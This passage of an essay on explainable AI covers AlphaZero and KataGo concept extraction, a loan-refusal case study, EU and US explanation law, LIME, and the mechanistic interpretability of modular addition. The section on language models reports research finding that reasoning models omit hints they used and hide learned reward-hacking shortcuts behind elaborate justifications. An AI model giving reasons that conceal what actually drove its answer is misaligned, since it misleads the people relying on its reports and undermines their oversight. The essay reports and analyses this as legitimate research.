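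**Teachability.** For each direction, the researchers collected other positions in which it separated the good line from the bad one. As a student, they used an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest, since a useful concept should help with positions the student has not seen. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate directions.

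To test for novelty, the researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in which its activity varied for each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed a further 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

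The novelty filter shows only that a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, as AlphaZero's own network represents both. A grandmaster might know the idea well but seldom get the chance to use it, so passing the filter doesn't prove that an idea is new to people. Schut and colleagues accept that the novelty of a chess idea is partly a matter of judgement, and that their method doesn't describe the idea in words that anyone could judge.

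### Four grandmasters

The researchers tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player first tried to solve about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

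| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The changes here come from the counts. Schut and colleagues print the last one as 6.)

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about one time in 18. That is encouraging but not conclusive, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Each player studied a different set of concepts, so no concept was tested on more than one player.

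The bigger gap is that the grandmasters had no control group. They may have learned only the general lesson that AlphaZero tends to play quiet, strange-looking moves, and begun to look for them. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players of this strength already look for unusual ideas routinely. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance. A control group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's continuations in random positions and then taken the same final test. If they had improved as much, the selected concepts would have added nothing. The study made this comparison for the student networks but not for the grandmasters, which is understandable given how few people could take part.

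### What one concept looks like

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then brought it back to e3. The pawn move weakens the shelter of Black's king and makes possible a queen sacrifice that would otherwise lose. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and go on developing with the better position.

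Schut and colleagues wrote this explanation themselves after studying AlphaZero's moves. A person can hold it in mind, and a strong player can check every step. It also shows when the idea fails, just as the reasons for avoiding the empty triangle in Go show when that advice fails.

The researchers had less success in saying what the concept is. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and later pushes a pawn in front of its own king, which beginners learn not to do. The researchers describe the common idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals, but that description fits a lot of good chess. They admit that exactly what the two examples share may not be clear. They also linked the concept to ones that people have already named, such as control of space and recapturing material, but those links don't define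 it. One grandmaster nevertheless went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four, and called the idea in one of them useful but "not natural". If that gain was real, the player learned something from the examples that nobody in the experiment could state.

### Turning a Go network's judgement into patterns

Students would have something more definite to learn if they knew what a network responds to. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) tried to work this out for KataGo's value network, the part that estimates who will win, in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*. They removed stones, recorded how the estimate changed, and used those changes to break the estimate into contributions from groups of stones.

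Suppose the score for White's advantage is 0 with neither of two stones, A and B, on the board, 0.2 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 1.1 with both. Separately the stones contribute 0.5, so the remaining 0.6 is the pair's contribution. For larger groups, the calculation subtracts the contributions of all the smaller groups inside them in the same way. These patterns count only when all of their stones are present, but Zhou and colleagues added another kind that counts when at least one is present.

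The number of groups doubles with every stone, so they analysed ten stones at a time and treated the rest of the board as fixed background. Between 80% and 85% of the patterns had almost no effect, but ten stones form 1,024 possible groups, so that still leaves more than 150 patterns for a small part of one position. Most of the patterns that mattered also involved many stones, and a student would have little use for a large pattern that may never come up again. In one example, patterns of three stones carried over to another board, while a pattern of eight did not.

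Some of this complexity may come from the method. In real games the two sides have similar numbers of stones, so removing stones creates lopsided boards unlike those KataGo trained on. This skews its estimates, and Zhou and colleagues had to correct for it. To get a simpler explanation, they also picked out small groups of stones that recurred inside several patterns and calculated how much each group contributed. Professional players found that many of the results matched their own understanding of the shapes and a few conflicted with it.

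The conflicts are the most interesting results for a student because they show where the usual advice may be wrong. But a number attached to three stones shows only that KataGo values the shape, and someone still has to work out what the shape does on the board.

### The student's part of the work

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen think players should do that work now, without waiting for researchers to extract ideas from the networks. In their view, learning requires a teacher who knows more than the student and can explain it in a way the student can follow. They compare a Go program, which doesn't explain its moves, to a teacher who cannot speak and can only point. The student therefore has to create situations where learning is possible.

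They recommend treating a game review as a scientific investigation. Before turning on the program, the player forms a hypothesis about why the game was lost, such as a misjudged position or a faulty plan, and then uses the program to test it. For example, a player who thinks a certain move works because of a friendly wall nearby can take the wall off the board and run the program again. If the program still recommends the move, the wall was probably not the reason. If the recommendation changes, the idea has survived one test, and the player can try it in other positions. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar for future experiments, in which grandmasters would play their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies.

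Egri-Nagy and Törmänen argue for this method from the philosophy of science and from watching how players use the programs. They do not compare it experimentally with simply looking up the best move, but it fits the rest of the evidence. The grandmasters got moves and continuations from AlphaZero, and Zhou and colleagues got numbers from KataGo. In both cases people had to find the reasons themselves, and for at least one concept they found reasons for single moves but not the principle connecting them.

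Weinberger's argument is therefore too strong if it means that people can get nothing usable from such networks. Professionals play better with them, and some of what they have learned goes beyond copying. But as with move 37, a sound reason for a move may have nothing to do with how the network chose it, and players cannot find out whether the two are related by solving more puzzles.

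## A refused loan: the full computation against reasons a person can use

Someone whose bank refuses them a loan because of a program's output needs more from an explanation than a Go player does. They may want to correct a mistake in their records, improve their chances next time, or argue that the bank treated them unfairly. To do any of these, they need to know what actually led to the refusal.

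Edward Lee, who doubts that explainable AI is achievable in any useful form, argues that a bank could disclose everything its network did without explaining anything.

### Why the full record is not an explanation

Lee (2022), in *Limits of Machines, Limits of Humans*, compares explanations with algorithms. An algorithm starts with input data, applies well-defined rules in a sequence of steps, and ends with a conclusion. Lee says an explanation has the same form, but must also be short and use rules that are "socially agreed upon".

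A loan officer might reason that people who have recently missed several payments often miss more, that this applicant missed four last year, and that the bank should therefore refuse the loan. This argument is short, and most people would accept its rule. Refusing everyone whose surname begins with K would be just as simple, but nobody would accept it as a reason. A network's calculation has billions of steps, and although everyone accepts the arithmetic, nobody has agreed that a bank should multiply an applicant's income by 0.37.

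In the recorded talk *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, Lee predicts that if the law demanded "algorithmic transparency", banks would let each customer download a file of several gigabytes listing every arithmetic operation behind the loan decision. This would satisfy a badly written rule, but a customer who was refused still couldn't tell whether the refusal was justified.

Lee says policymakers are often surprised that the programmers can't explain a decision either. He has written such programs himself and has "no clue" how they reach a particular decision. In *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, he explains that the same program would make different decisions if it were trained slightly differently, so the explanation must lie in the weights. But these are millions of numbers with no simple relation to the inputs or the possible decisions. Lee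 compares describing the arithmetic to describing the outbreak of a war in terms of protons and electrons, where every statement might be true but none would explain why the war began.

Lee also thinks networks are more like fast, intuitive human thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, than like slow, step-by-step thinking, which Kahneman calls System 2. Lee stresses that this is an analogy and complains that the press has misquoted him as saying that networks have intuitions. When someone makes a snap judgement about a stranger, the only accurate explanation may be that millions of neurons fired. He thinks the reasons people give match the real origin of their decisions only when slow thinking dominates.

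If he is right, a loan officer's instinctive refusal is as hard to explain as a network's. But a bank that distrusts its officers' instincts can make them apply written criteria, so the comparison doesn't excuse a bank for choosing an opaque network.

Lee shows convincingly that the full record of a calculation is not an explanation. His argument that no useful explanation exists is weaker because he assumes, as Weinberger does about AlphaGo, that no shorter account exists. A bank can find at least part of a shorter account of a loan decision without understanding the weights.

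### A scorecard that supplies its own reasons

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on four items and lends to anyone who gets at least 60 points. The numbers are invented.

| Item | How the bank awards points | The applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | 1 for each 1,000, up to 40 | 27,000 | 27 |
| Years in current job | 3 for each year, up to 15 | 2 | 6 |
| Existing debt | 20, minus 1 for each 1,000 owed | 9,000 | 11 |
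| Missed payments in the past two years | 20, minus 10 for each | 1 | 10 |
| Total | | | 54 |

The applicant is six points short, and she can check the whole calculation in a minute. If the missed payment is an error in the bank's records, correcting it would bring her to 64 points. Otherwise she can work out every way to gain the six points: earning 6,000 more, owing 6,000 less, staying in her job two more years, or a combination such as 3,000 more income and 3,000 less debt. Any of these will work as long as the bank keeps the same scorecard.

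Even here, the main reason for the refusal depends on what her points are compared with. Compared with the maximum for each item, she lost 13 points on income, nine on her job, nine on debt and ten on the missed payment, so her income looks like the main reason. But suppose successful applicants average 30, 12, 13 and 18 points on the four items. Compared with them, she is three points down on income, six on her job, two on debt and eight on the missed payment, which makes the missed payment the main reason. Both comparisons are accurate, so the bank has to decide which one to report.

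The scorecard explains the refusal completely but doesn't justify it. To justify it, the bank would need to show that people with more points are more likely to repay, and that the items are fair to use. The applicant can at least start that argument, because she can see the rules. She might object that giving points for years in a job disadvantages people who have just returned to work after raising children, and the bank would have to answer her.

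### One sentence from a network

Now suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a neural network. The network takes the same four items, along with 200 others, and estimates the chance that an applicant will repay. The bank lends if the estimate is at least 90%, and this applicant's is 88%. Nobody at the bank can explain how the network produced that estimate, but anyone with access can run it again, changing only the income.

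| Income entered | Estimated chance of repayment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 27,000 | 88.0% | Refuse |
| 28,000 | 88.7% | Refuse |
| 29,000 | 89.4% | Refuse |
| 30,000 | 90.1% | Accept |
| 34,000 | 89.6% | Refuse |

The bank can tell the applicant, "With 3,000 more income you would have been accepted." This is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if the facts had been different. The bank found it by running the network a few more times, without needing to know the weights. The statement is true and easy to remember, and from it she learns that her income made a difference. If the bank recorded her income as 27,000 when it is really 30,000, she also knows that the mistake caused the refusal.

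The sentence doesn't guarantee her a loan if she earns more, though. The last row of the table shows that she would be refused again at 34,000. That couldn't happen with the scorecard, where a higher income never loses points, but it can happen with a network unless its designers build in the same rule. The counterfactual also assumes that nothing else changes. If she gets the extra 3,000 by moving to a better-paid job, her years in her current job go back to zero, and the network may refuse her for that. The bank may also have retrained the network by the time she applies again.

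A counterfactual can also be selective. Repaying 2,000 of debt or living in a different postcode might also have changed the decision. If the bank mentions only her income, it tells her the truth but hides the possible effect of her postcode, which she would most want to challenge. This can mislead her in much the same way as a rationalisation, even though a higher income really would have changed the result.

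The sentence also doesn't justify the refusal, because it gives no reason to think that 90% is the right threshold or that people who earn 30,000 are safer borrowers than people who earn 27,000. Counterfactuals are more useful for exposing a bad decision. If changing only the applicant's recorded sex turns a refusal into an acceptance, she has strong grounds for complaint, whatever else the network computes. But a network that gives the same answer for both sexes may still treat women unfairly by relying on other items that tend to differ between women and men.

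### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lee reported in 2022 that legal scholars thought the regulation's right to an explanation was neither valid nor enforceable. But in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have a genuine right to an explanation.

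The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and said trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court found this was not enough to let her understand her score, but she had to go back to court to get the decision enforced. An expert appointed by the second court thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

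The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that a firm cannot meet its duty to explain a decision by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Lee's imaginary bank, with its file of several gigabytes, would therefore break the law. A firm must still describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", however complex the calculation, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The court added that a firm could meet its duty by telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual.

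The words "actually applied" matter because a firm can give a clear account that doesn't match its decision. According to the Vienna court, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK suggested that her credit was good, although the real assessment had led to the refusal. The Court of Justice said that if there were two such results, the firm would have to explain the difference. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that a firm claiming a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

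The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, even if an employee has the final say. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing trade body Leaseurope notes.

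It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. In July 2026 the European Union amended the act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the amendment moved the obligations for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But the amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general start date, and the exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* do not mention Article 86. On a plain reading, the right to an explanation already applies. However, the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027. A court may have to settle the question.

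American law requires reasons closer to the scorecard's. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons. It is not enough to tell applicants that they missed the qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. Lenders usually give no more than four reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with the credit limits. A bank with a scorecard can read these reasons off the points once it has chosen a comparison, but a bank with a network has to estimate which inputs mattered most. The sentence about 3,000 more income doesn't provide that estimate, because it doesn't show how income compares with the other 203 items.

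### A machine for producing reasons

Lee thinks laws of this kind will backfire. He predicts that as soon as the law can force organisations to explain their decisions, somebody will train a network to provide a convincing explanation for any decision.

People already do something similar. Lee cites an experiment, described by the writer Nassim Taleb, in which people chose their favourite of twelve identical pairs of stockings and explained their choices by colour, texture and feel. He also cites a study of a patient whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. The half that controls speech saw a picture of a chicken's foot, and the other half saw a snowy field. Asked to choose matching pictures, the patient correctly picked a chicken and a shovel. Asked why they had chosen the shovel, the patient said it was for cleaning out the chicken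 coop. The speaking half had not seen the snow, so it came up with a reason that fitted the chicken's foot.

Lee describes how to build a machine that does this. One network receives the facts of a case and the decision, and writes an explanation of at most a dozen steps. A second network receives the decision and an explanation, and predicts whether a person or a machine wrote the explanation. Engineers train the two against each other. When the second network identifies a machine-written explanation, they adjust the first network's weights to make its next attempt more convincing. If the second network mistakes one for a person's, they adjust its weights to make it better at telling the two apart. Eventually the first network's explanations should be very hard to tell from human ones.

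The contest doesn't reward the writer for being right about why the bank refused the loan, and the writer never sees the bank's network. It would write the same explanation whether the refusal came from a scorecard, a neural network or a coin toss. Applicants might be worse off than with no explanation because, as Lee points out, decisions with such convincing reasons would be very hard to overturn.

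Lee also considers a less harmful use, in which the machine argues both for convicting and for acquitting a defendant, and a person decides which case is stronger. A refused applicant's lawyer could test the bank's explanation in a similar way, by asking the machine to explain the decision as if the bank had accepted the applicant. If that explanation was just as convincing, the explanation for the refusal would be no evidence of what caused it.

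### What language models leave out of their reasoning

Lee's prediction can now come true without a specially built machine. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can write a plausible reason for almost anything, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning reliably showed what led to the answer, a bank could assess applicants with a language model and give them its reasoning as the explanation.

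Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint was very probably the cause. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using it in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

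Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks where a shortcut earned a reward for wrong answers. The models learned to take it more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Some wrote elaborate arguments for the wrong answer instead. Anthropic has found that Claude's account of how it adds two numbers doesn't match what happens inside the network.

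This supports part of Lee's warning. Nobody had trained these models to defend decisions against complaints, but they still produced reasons that left out the real cause. A language model that refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode could likewise give a sensible explanation based on debt and income.

Written reasoning is more reliable, however, when the model needs it to reach the answer. Later in 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran similar tests with hints that took several steps to use. The models nearly always revealed these hints in their reasoning, probably because they couldn't work through the steps without writing them down. But a prejudice about a postcode requires no working out, so a model can leave it unmentioned. The models in Anthropic's tests are well over a year old, and their exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

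Anthropic's method could help refused applicants. The researchers found that the models gave incomplete reasons when they changed one thing in the input and watched the answer. The bank found its counterfactual about income the same way. An investigator with access to a bank's system could use this method to test the bank's written explanation. If the explanation gives only debt as the reason, but changing the postcode alone reverses the decision, the explanation left out something that mattered.

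### A simplified explanation can still be informative

Critics of explainable AI often go further than Lee's warning about machines built to persuade, and think that any simple model offered as an explanation of a complex network is a rationalisation. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalisation objection and tries to answer it. His main example is LIME, a widely used method that explains a single decision by building a simpler model of how the network behaves in similar cases.

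For the refused loan, LIME would create many imaginary applicants by varying the real one's income, debt and other details. It would run the bank's network on each of them and record the results. It would then look for a simple formula that reproduces those results, giving most importance to the imaginary applicants who are most like the real one. The formula might be:

estimated chance = 88 + 0.7 × (extra income in thousands) − 0.5 × (extra debt in thousands)

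The bank could now report that, for someone in this applicant's position, a change of 1,000 in income matters somewhat more than the same change in debt. With 3,000 more income, the formula and the network both give 90.1%. With 7,000 more, the formula gives 92.9% and predicts an acceptance, but the network gives 89.6% and the bank refuses the loan.

The rationalisation objection rests on these two differences. Because the formula works nothing like the network and sometimes gives a different answer, critics conclude that it cannot provide any significant understanding of the network, only a false feeling of understanding. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion. He points out that some disagreement is unavoidable, because if a simple formula always agreed with the network, the bank could use the formula and throw the network away.

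He replies that scientists learn from inaccurate models all the time. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature. It treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another, which is not true of any real gas. Students still learn something about gases from the law. A biologist's model of why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours goes further and assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce without sex. Leaving out the incidental details of real bat life lets us see how sharing can benefit the bats that do it.

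Scientists call deliberate inaccuracies of this kind idealisations. Fleisher argues that LIME's idealisations are useful for the same reasons as those in science. Both make a model simple enough to follow, show which factors make little difference, and direct attention to the patterns a person cares about. An applicant is much more likely to benefit from learning what a modest rise in income would do than from a formula that covers every level of income.

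He gives an example in which such a model revealed an unwelcome fact about a network. The network was good at telling wolves from huskies in pictures, but LIME showed that it was relying on the snow in the background. Someone who only wanted to make the network look sensible would have mentioned the animals' ears or muzzles. The simplified model was informative because its builders derived it from tests of the network.

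This is also the difference between LIME and Lee's explanation machine. LIME's formula depends on how the bank's network responds, so a different network would usually lead to a different formula. Lee's machine would give the same explanation whatever the network did. Fleisher's defence therefore covers LIME but not Lee's machine, so he and Lee disagree less than they seem to. Fleisher himself insists that if a bank tells an applicant her income was too low, it has respected her right to an explanation only if income really drove the decision.

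Lee and Fleisher disagree about what an explanation has to be. Lee wants a short chain of reasoning that leads to the decision. Fleisher requires only information about causes that a person can use, for example to predict the effect of a change. The counterfactual about 3,000 more in income meets Fleisher's standard but not Lee's, since it contains no reasoning. Fleisher's standard seems the more practical one in a dispute over a loan, because the applicant needs to correct, improve or contest something. The counterfactual doesn't explain why income affects the network's output as it does, and someone would have to examine the network's internal workings to find out.

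The comparison with science also has a weakness, which Fleisher partly concedes. Physicists know fairly well when the ideal gas law stops working, and they agree on how to check. Different methods for explaining networks often give different answers about which factors mattered most in the same decision, and people can deliberately build systems that fool some of these methods. Fleisher thinks these are the problems of a young field, and that good methods should have to earn trust as scientific models do, by making successful predictions. But unlike a physicist studying gases, a bank has a motive to prefer some explanations over others. If one method attributes the refusal to the applicant's income and another to her postcode, the bank can choose which to report.

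Somebody other than the bank must therefore be able to run the network and compare its answers with the explanation. In one respect this is easier than testing a theory about bats, because an investigator can run the network on as many made-up applicants as needed. The applicant can't do this herself, because she receives only the explanation. The ruling in CK's case at least lets an authority or a court see what a firm wants to keep secret, but a firm can hand over its formula without letting anyone run its system.

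## A small network explained almost completely: addition on a clock

A refused applicant can learn from a counterfactual that her income made a difference, but not what the bank's network did with it. Researchers have worked out nearly every step between input and output in one much smaller network, which adds numbers the way people add hours on a clock. Eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 7 + 8 is 15 and taking away a full turn of 12 hours leaves 3. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12.

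In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours numbered from 0 to 112. The network was a transformer, the kind behind chatbots, but with a single layer and, going by its dimensions, about 226,000 weights. It takes two numbers and scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the highest-scoring answer is its output. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too, so it must have learned more than a list of answers.

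This task doesn't require a neural network, but it suits research because people already know the mathematics, which makes it easier to recognise the procedure a network has learned.

### Numbers as angles

The learned procedure turns each number into an angle. On a 12-hour clock every hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. Their sum is 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock.

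The network stores each angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and they are the same for 450 degrees as for 90, so full turns drop out automatically. Two rules from school trigonometry give the coordinates of a sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The coordinates of 7 are −0.87 and −0.5, and those of 8 are −0.5 and −0.87. The first rule gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point with coordinates 0 and 1 is at 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

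The network then has to turn this point into an answer. If a and b are the two inputs and w is the angle of one hour, each candidate answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine of zero is 1, and every other angle on the clock has a smaller cosine, so the right answer always scores highest. A third rule gives the same score from numbers the network already has:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

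For candidate 3, this is 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. For candidate 4, it is 0 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0.87 = 0.87. The right answer scores highest, but not by much. With 113 hours, the second-highest score is 0.998, so a tiny error anywhere in the calculation could make a wrong answer score highest.

To widen the gap, the network repeats the calculation at other frequencies. At frequency 5, an hour on the 12-hour clock counts as 150 degrees instead of 30, so 7 becomes 1,050 degrees and 8 becomes 1,200. They add up to 2,250 degrees, which is six full turns plus 90 degrees. The candidate 3 also lands on 90 degrees and scores 1 again, but 4 lands on 240 degrees and scores −0.87. The network then adds up each candidate's scores.

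| Candidate answer to 7 + 8 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The totals for the neighbours 2 and 4 have dropped to 0, and 1 and 5 now have the next-highest totals, half that of the right answer. Adding frequency 3 would raise the right answer's total to 3 and leave every other candidate's at 0 or below.

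The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out.

The trigonometric rules multiply one input's coordinates by the other's, which is awkward for a network because most of its parts only multiply by fixed weights. This network multiplies them mainly through attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the input. Attention takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the inputs. When one number sets the weight and the other is part of what gets averaged, the result contains their product. Two of the network's four attention units form such products, and the other two mostly make the coordinates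 larger. A layer of 512 neurons, like the hidden units in the sorting network, completes the sums.

### Checking the explanation against the network

Nanda and colleagues examined the weights to find out whether the network uses this procedure. Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a random list would need all the frequencies. The weights that turn the inputs into coordinates contain only six frequencies in any substantial amount, and the rest of the network uses five of these.

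The weights that turn the neurons' activity into scores are made up almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with less than 0.55% left over. The activity that feeds each wave should follow the cosine or sine of a + b, and that formula accounts for 93% to 98% of the variation. The network produces about 1.4 million scores across all questions and candidates, and a formula with five adjustable numbers, one for each frequency, accounts for 95% of the variation in them.

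The researchers also changed the network and measured its loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of about 4.7.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Replace all the scores with the five-frequency formula | 0.00000005 |
| Remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
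| Remove the ten waves from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

Removing the ten waves makes the network perform worse than blind guessing. Replacing its scores with those given by the explanation makes it perform slightly better, so the parts the explanation leaves out seem to be mostly noise. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also clearly harms performance, while removing any of the other 51 does no harm.

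This explanation is small enough for a person to follow if the limit is a few dozen steps. Tracing one sum through the full network takes roughly 277,000 multiplications, or three days at one per second. With a table of cosines and sines, a person using the explanation needs 20 multiplications to combine two inputs at all five frequencies, and ten more to score each candidate answer. Working out why the network scored one answer above another therefore takes about 40 steps. Scoring all 113 candidates takes about 20 minutes at the same rate.

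The explanation is not quite complete. Each of the 433 neurons in the table follows a simple formula at a single frequency fairly well, but the other 79 don't. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) also point out that Nanda and colleagues tested the steps separately but not in sequence. If each of five steps is wrong for 2% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong for as many as 10%. Palumbo and colleagues therefore also tested the steps in sequence, and report that the explanation passes.

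They also explained a second small transformer, trained to decide whether ten simple logical conditions on five yes-or-no variables can all be true at once. The network first parses the conditions and then in effect tests different combinations of yes and no, of which there are only 32. Studying attention was enough to explain the first of its two layers, but to explain the second, the researchers had to use a computer to fit decision trees to the network's activity.

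### Watching the procedure form

The explanation also solved a puzzle about training. The addition network soon got every training question right but kept failing on questions it hadn't trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, it began to get those right too. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Judging by its answers alone, the network seems to learn the method all at once.

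Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network uses, they could test for them at every stage of training. For the first 1,400 passes, removing those frequencies from the scores made little difference, so the network was relying on memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them did more and more damage, although performance on new questions hardly changed. The procedure was already forming, but the memorised answers masked its effect. Over the next few thousand passes the memorised part faded, and the network began to answer new questions correctly.

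The memorised part faded because training included weight decay, a steady pressure to make all weights smaller, and memorising takes larger weights than the clock procedure does. When the researchers trained networks without weight decay or a similar pressure, there was no grokking.

In Søgaard's terms, this makes the network a little less training-opaque. People can now explain why a general procedure replaced a memorised one, but not why training led to frequency 14 rather than 15. Four more networks, trained the same way from different random starting weights, learned the same procedure with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks.

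### A different procedure with the same answers

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small changes in design can lead a network trained on the same task to learn a different procedure from the one these five networks share. They call the shared procedure the Clock and the alternative the Pizza.

On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3. The Pizza method gets this answer by marking both hours on the rim and finding the point halfway between them, which lies at 225 degrees. The point halfway between 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies opposite, at 45 degrees. All pairs that add up to 3 have their halfway points on this one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network therefore only has to compute which pair of opposite slices the halfway point falls in.

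This method doesn't require the network to multiply one input by the other. It has to double the angle of the halfway point, and it can do that roughly by ignoring minus signs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is the Clock's score multiplied by an extra factor:

|cos(w(a − b) ÷ 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks as the two inputs get further apart on the clock. It is 0.97 for 7 and 8, 0.26 for 5 and 10, and zero for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have the centre of the clock as their halfway point, although their sums differ. A network that used only one such pizza would give all three pairs the same output.

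Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to identify which method each network used. They trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with attention fixed to weight both inputs equally. When they kept one circle of coordinates at a time in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for 75%. With one circle, this network got 33% of the sums right and failed at particular distances between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, which fail at different distances, it got 91% right. The network with normal attention got every sum right with three circles, and its failures with one circle did not depend on the distance between the inputs.

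When the researchers varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch, and some networks seemed to use both methods at once.

The Pizza is as easy to explain as the Clock, so it does not show that small networks are beyond human understanding. But its existence makes it risky to assume that an explanation of one network applies to another. As with the two sorting networks, you can't tell which procedure a network uses from its answers alone.

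More troubling, most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained fit neither description. Among the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or complicated curves, and the researchers left them for later study. Many of the networks in the study had weakened attention, which designers would not normally choose, so we can't infer from these shares how often ordinary transformers learn the Clock. Nanda and colleagues had found broadly the same procedure in networks with more layers and with other numbers of hours. But if researchers study only the networks that look familiar, they will overestimate how many networks they can explain.

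### Two explanations of the same networks

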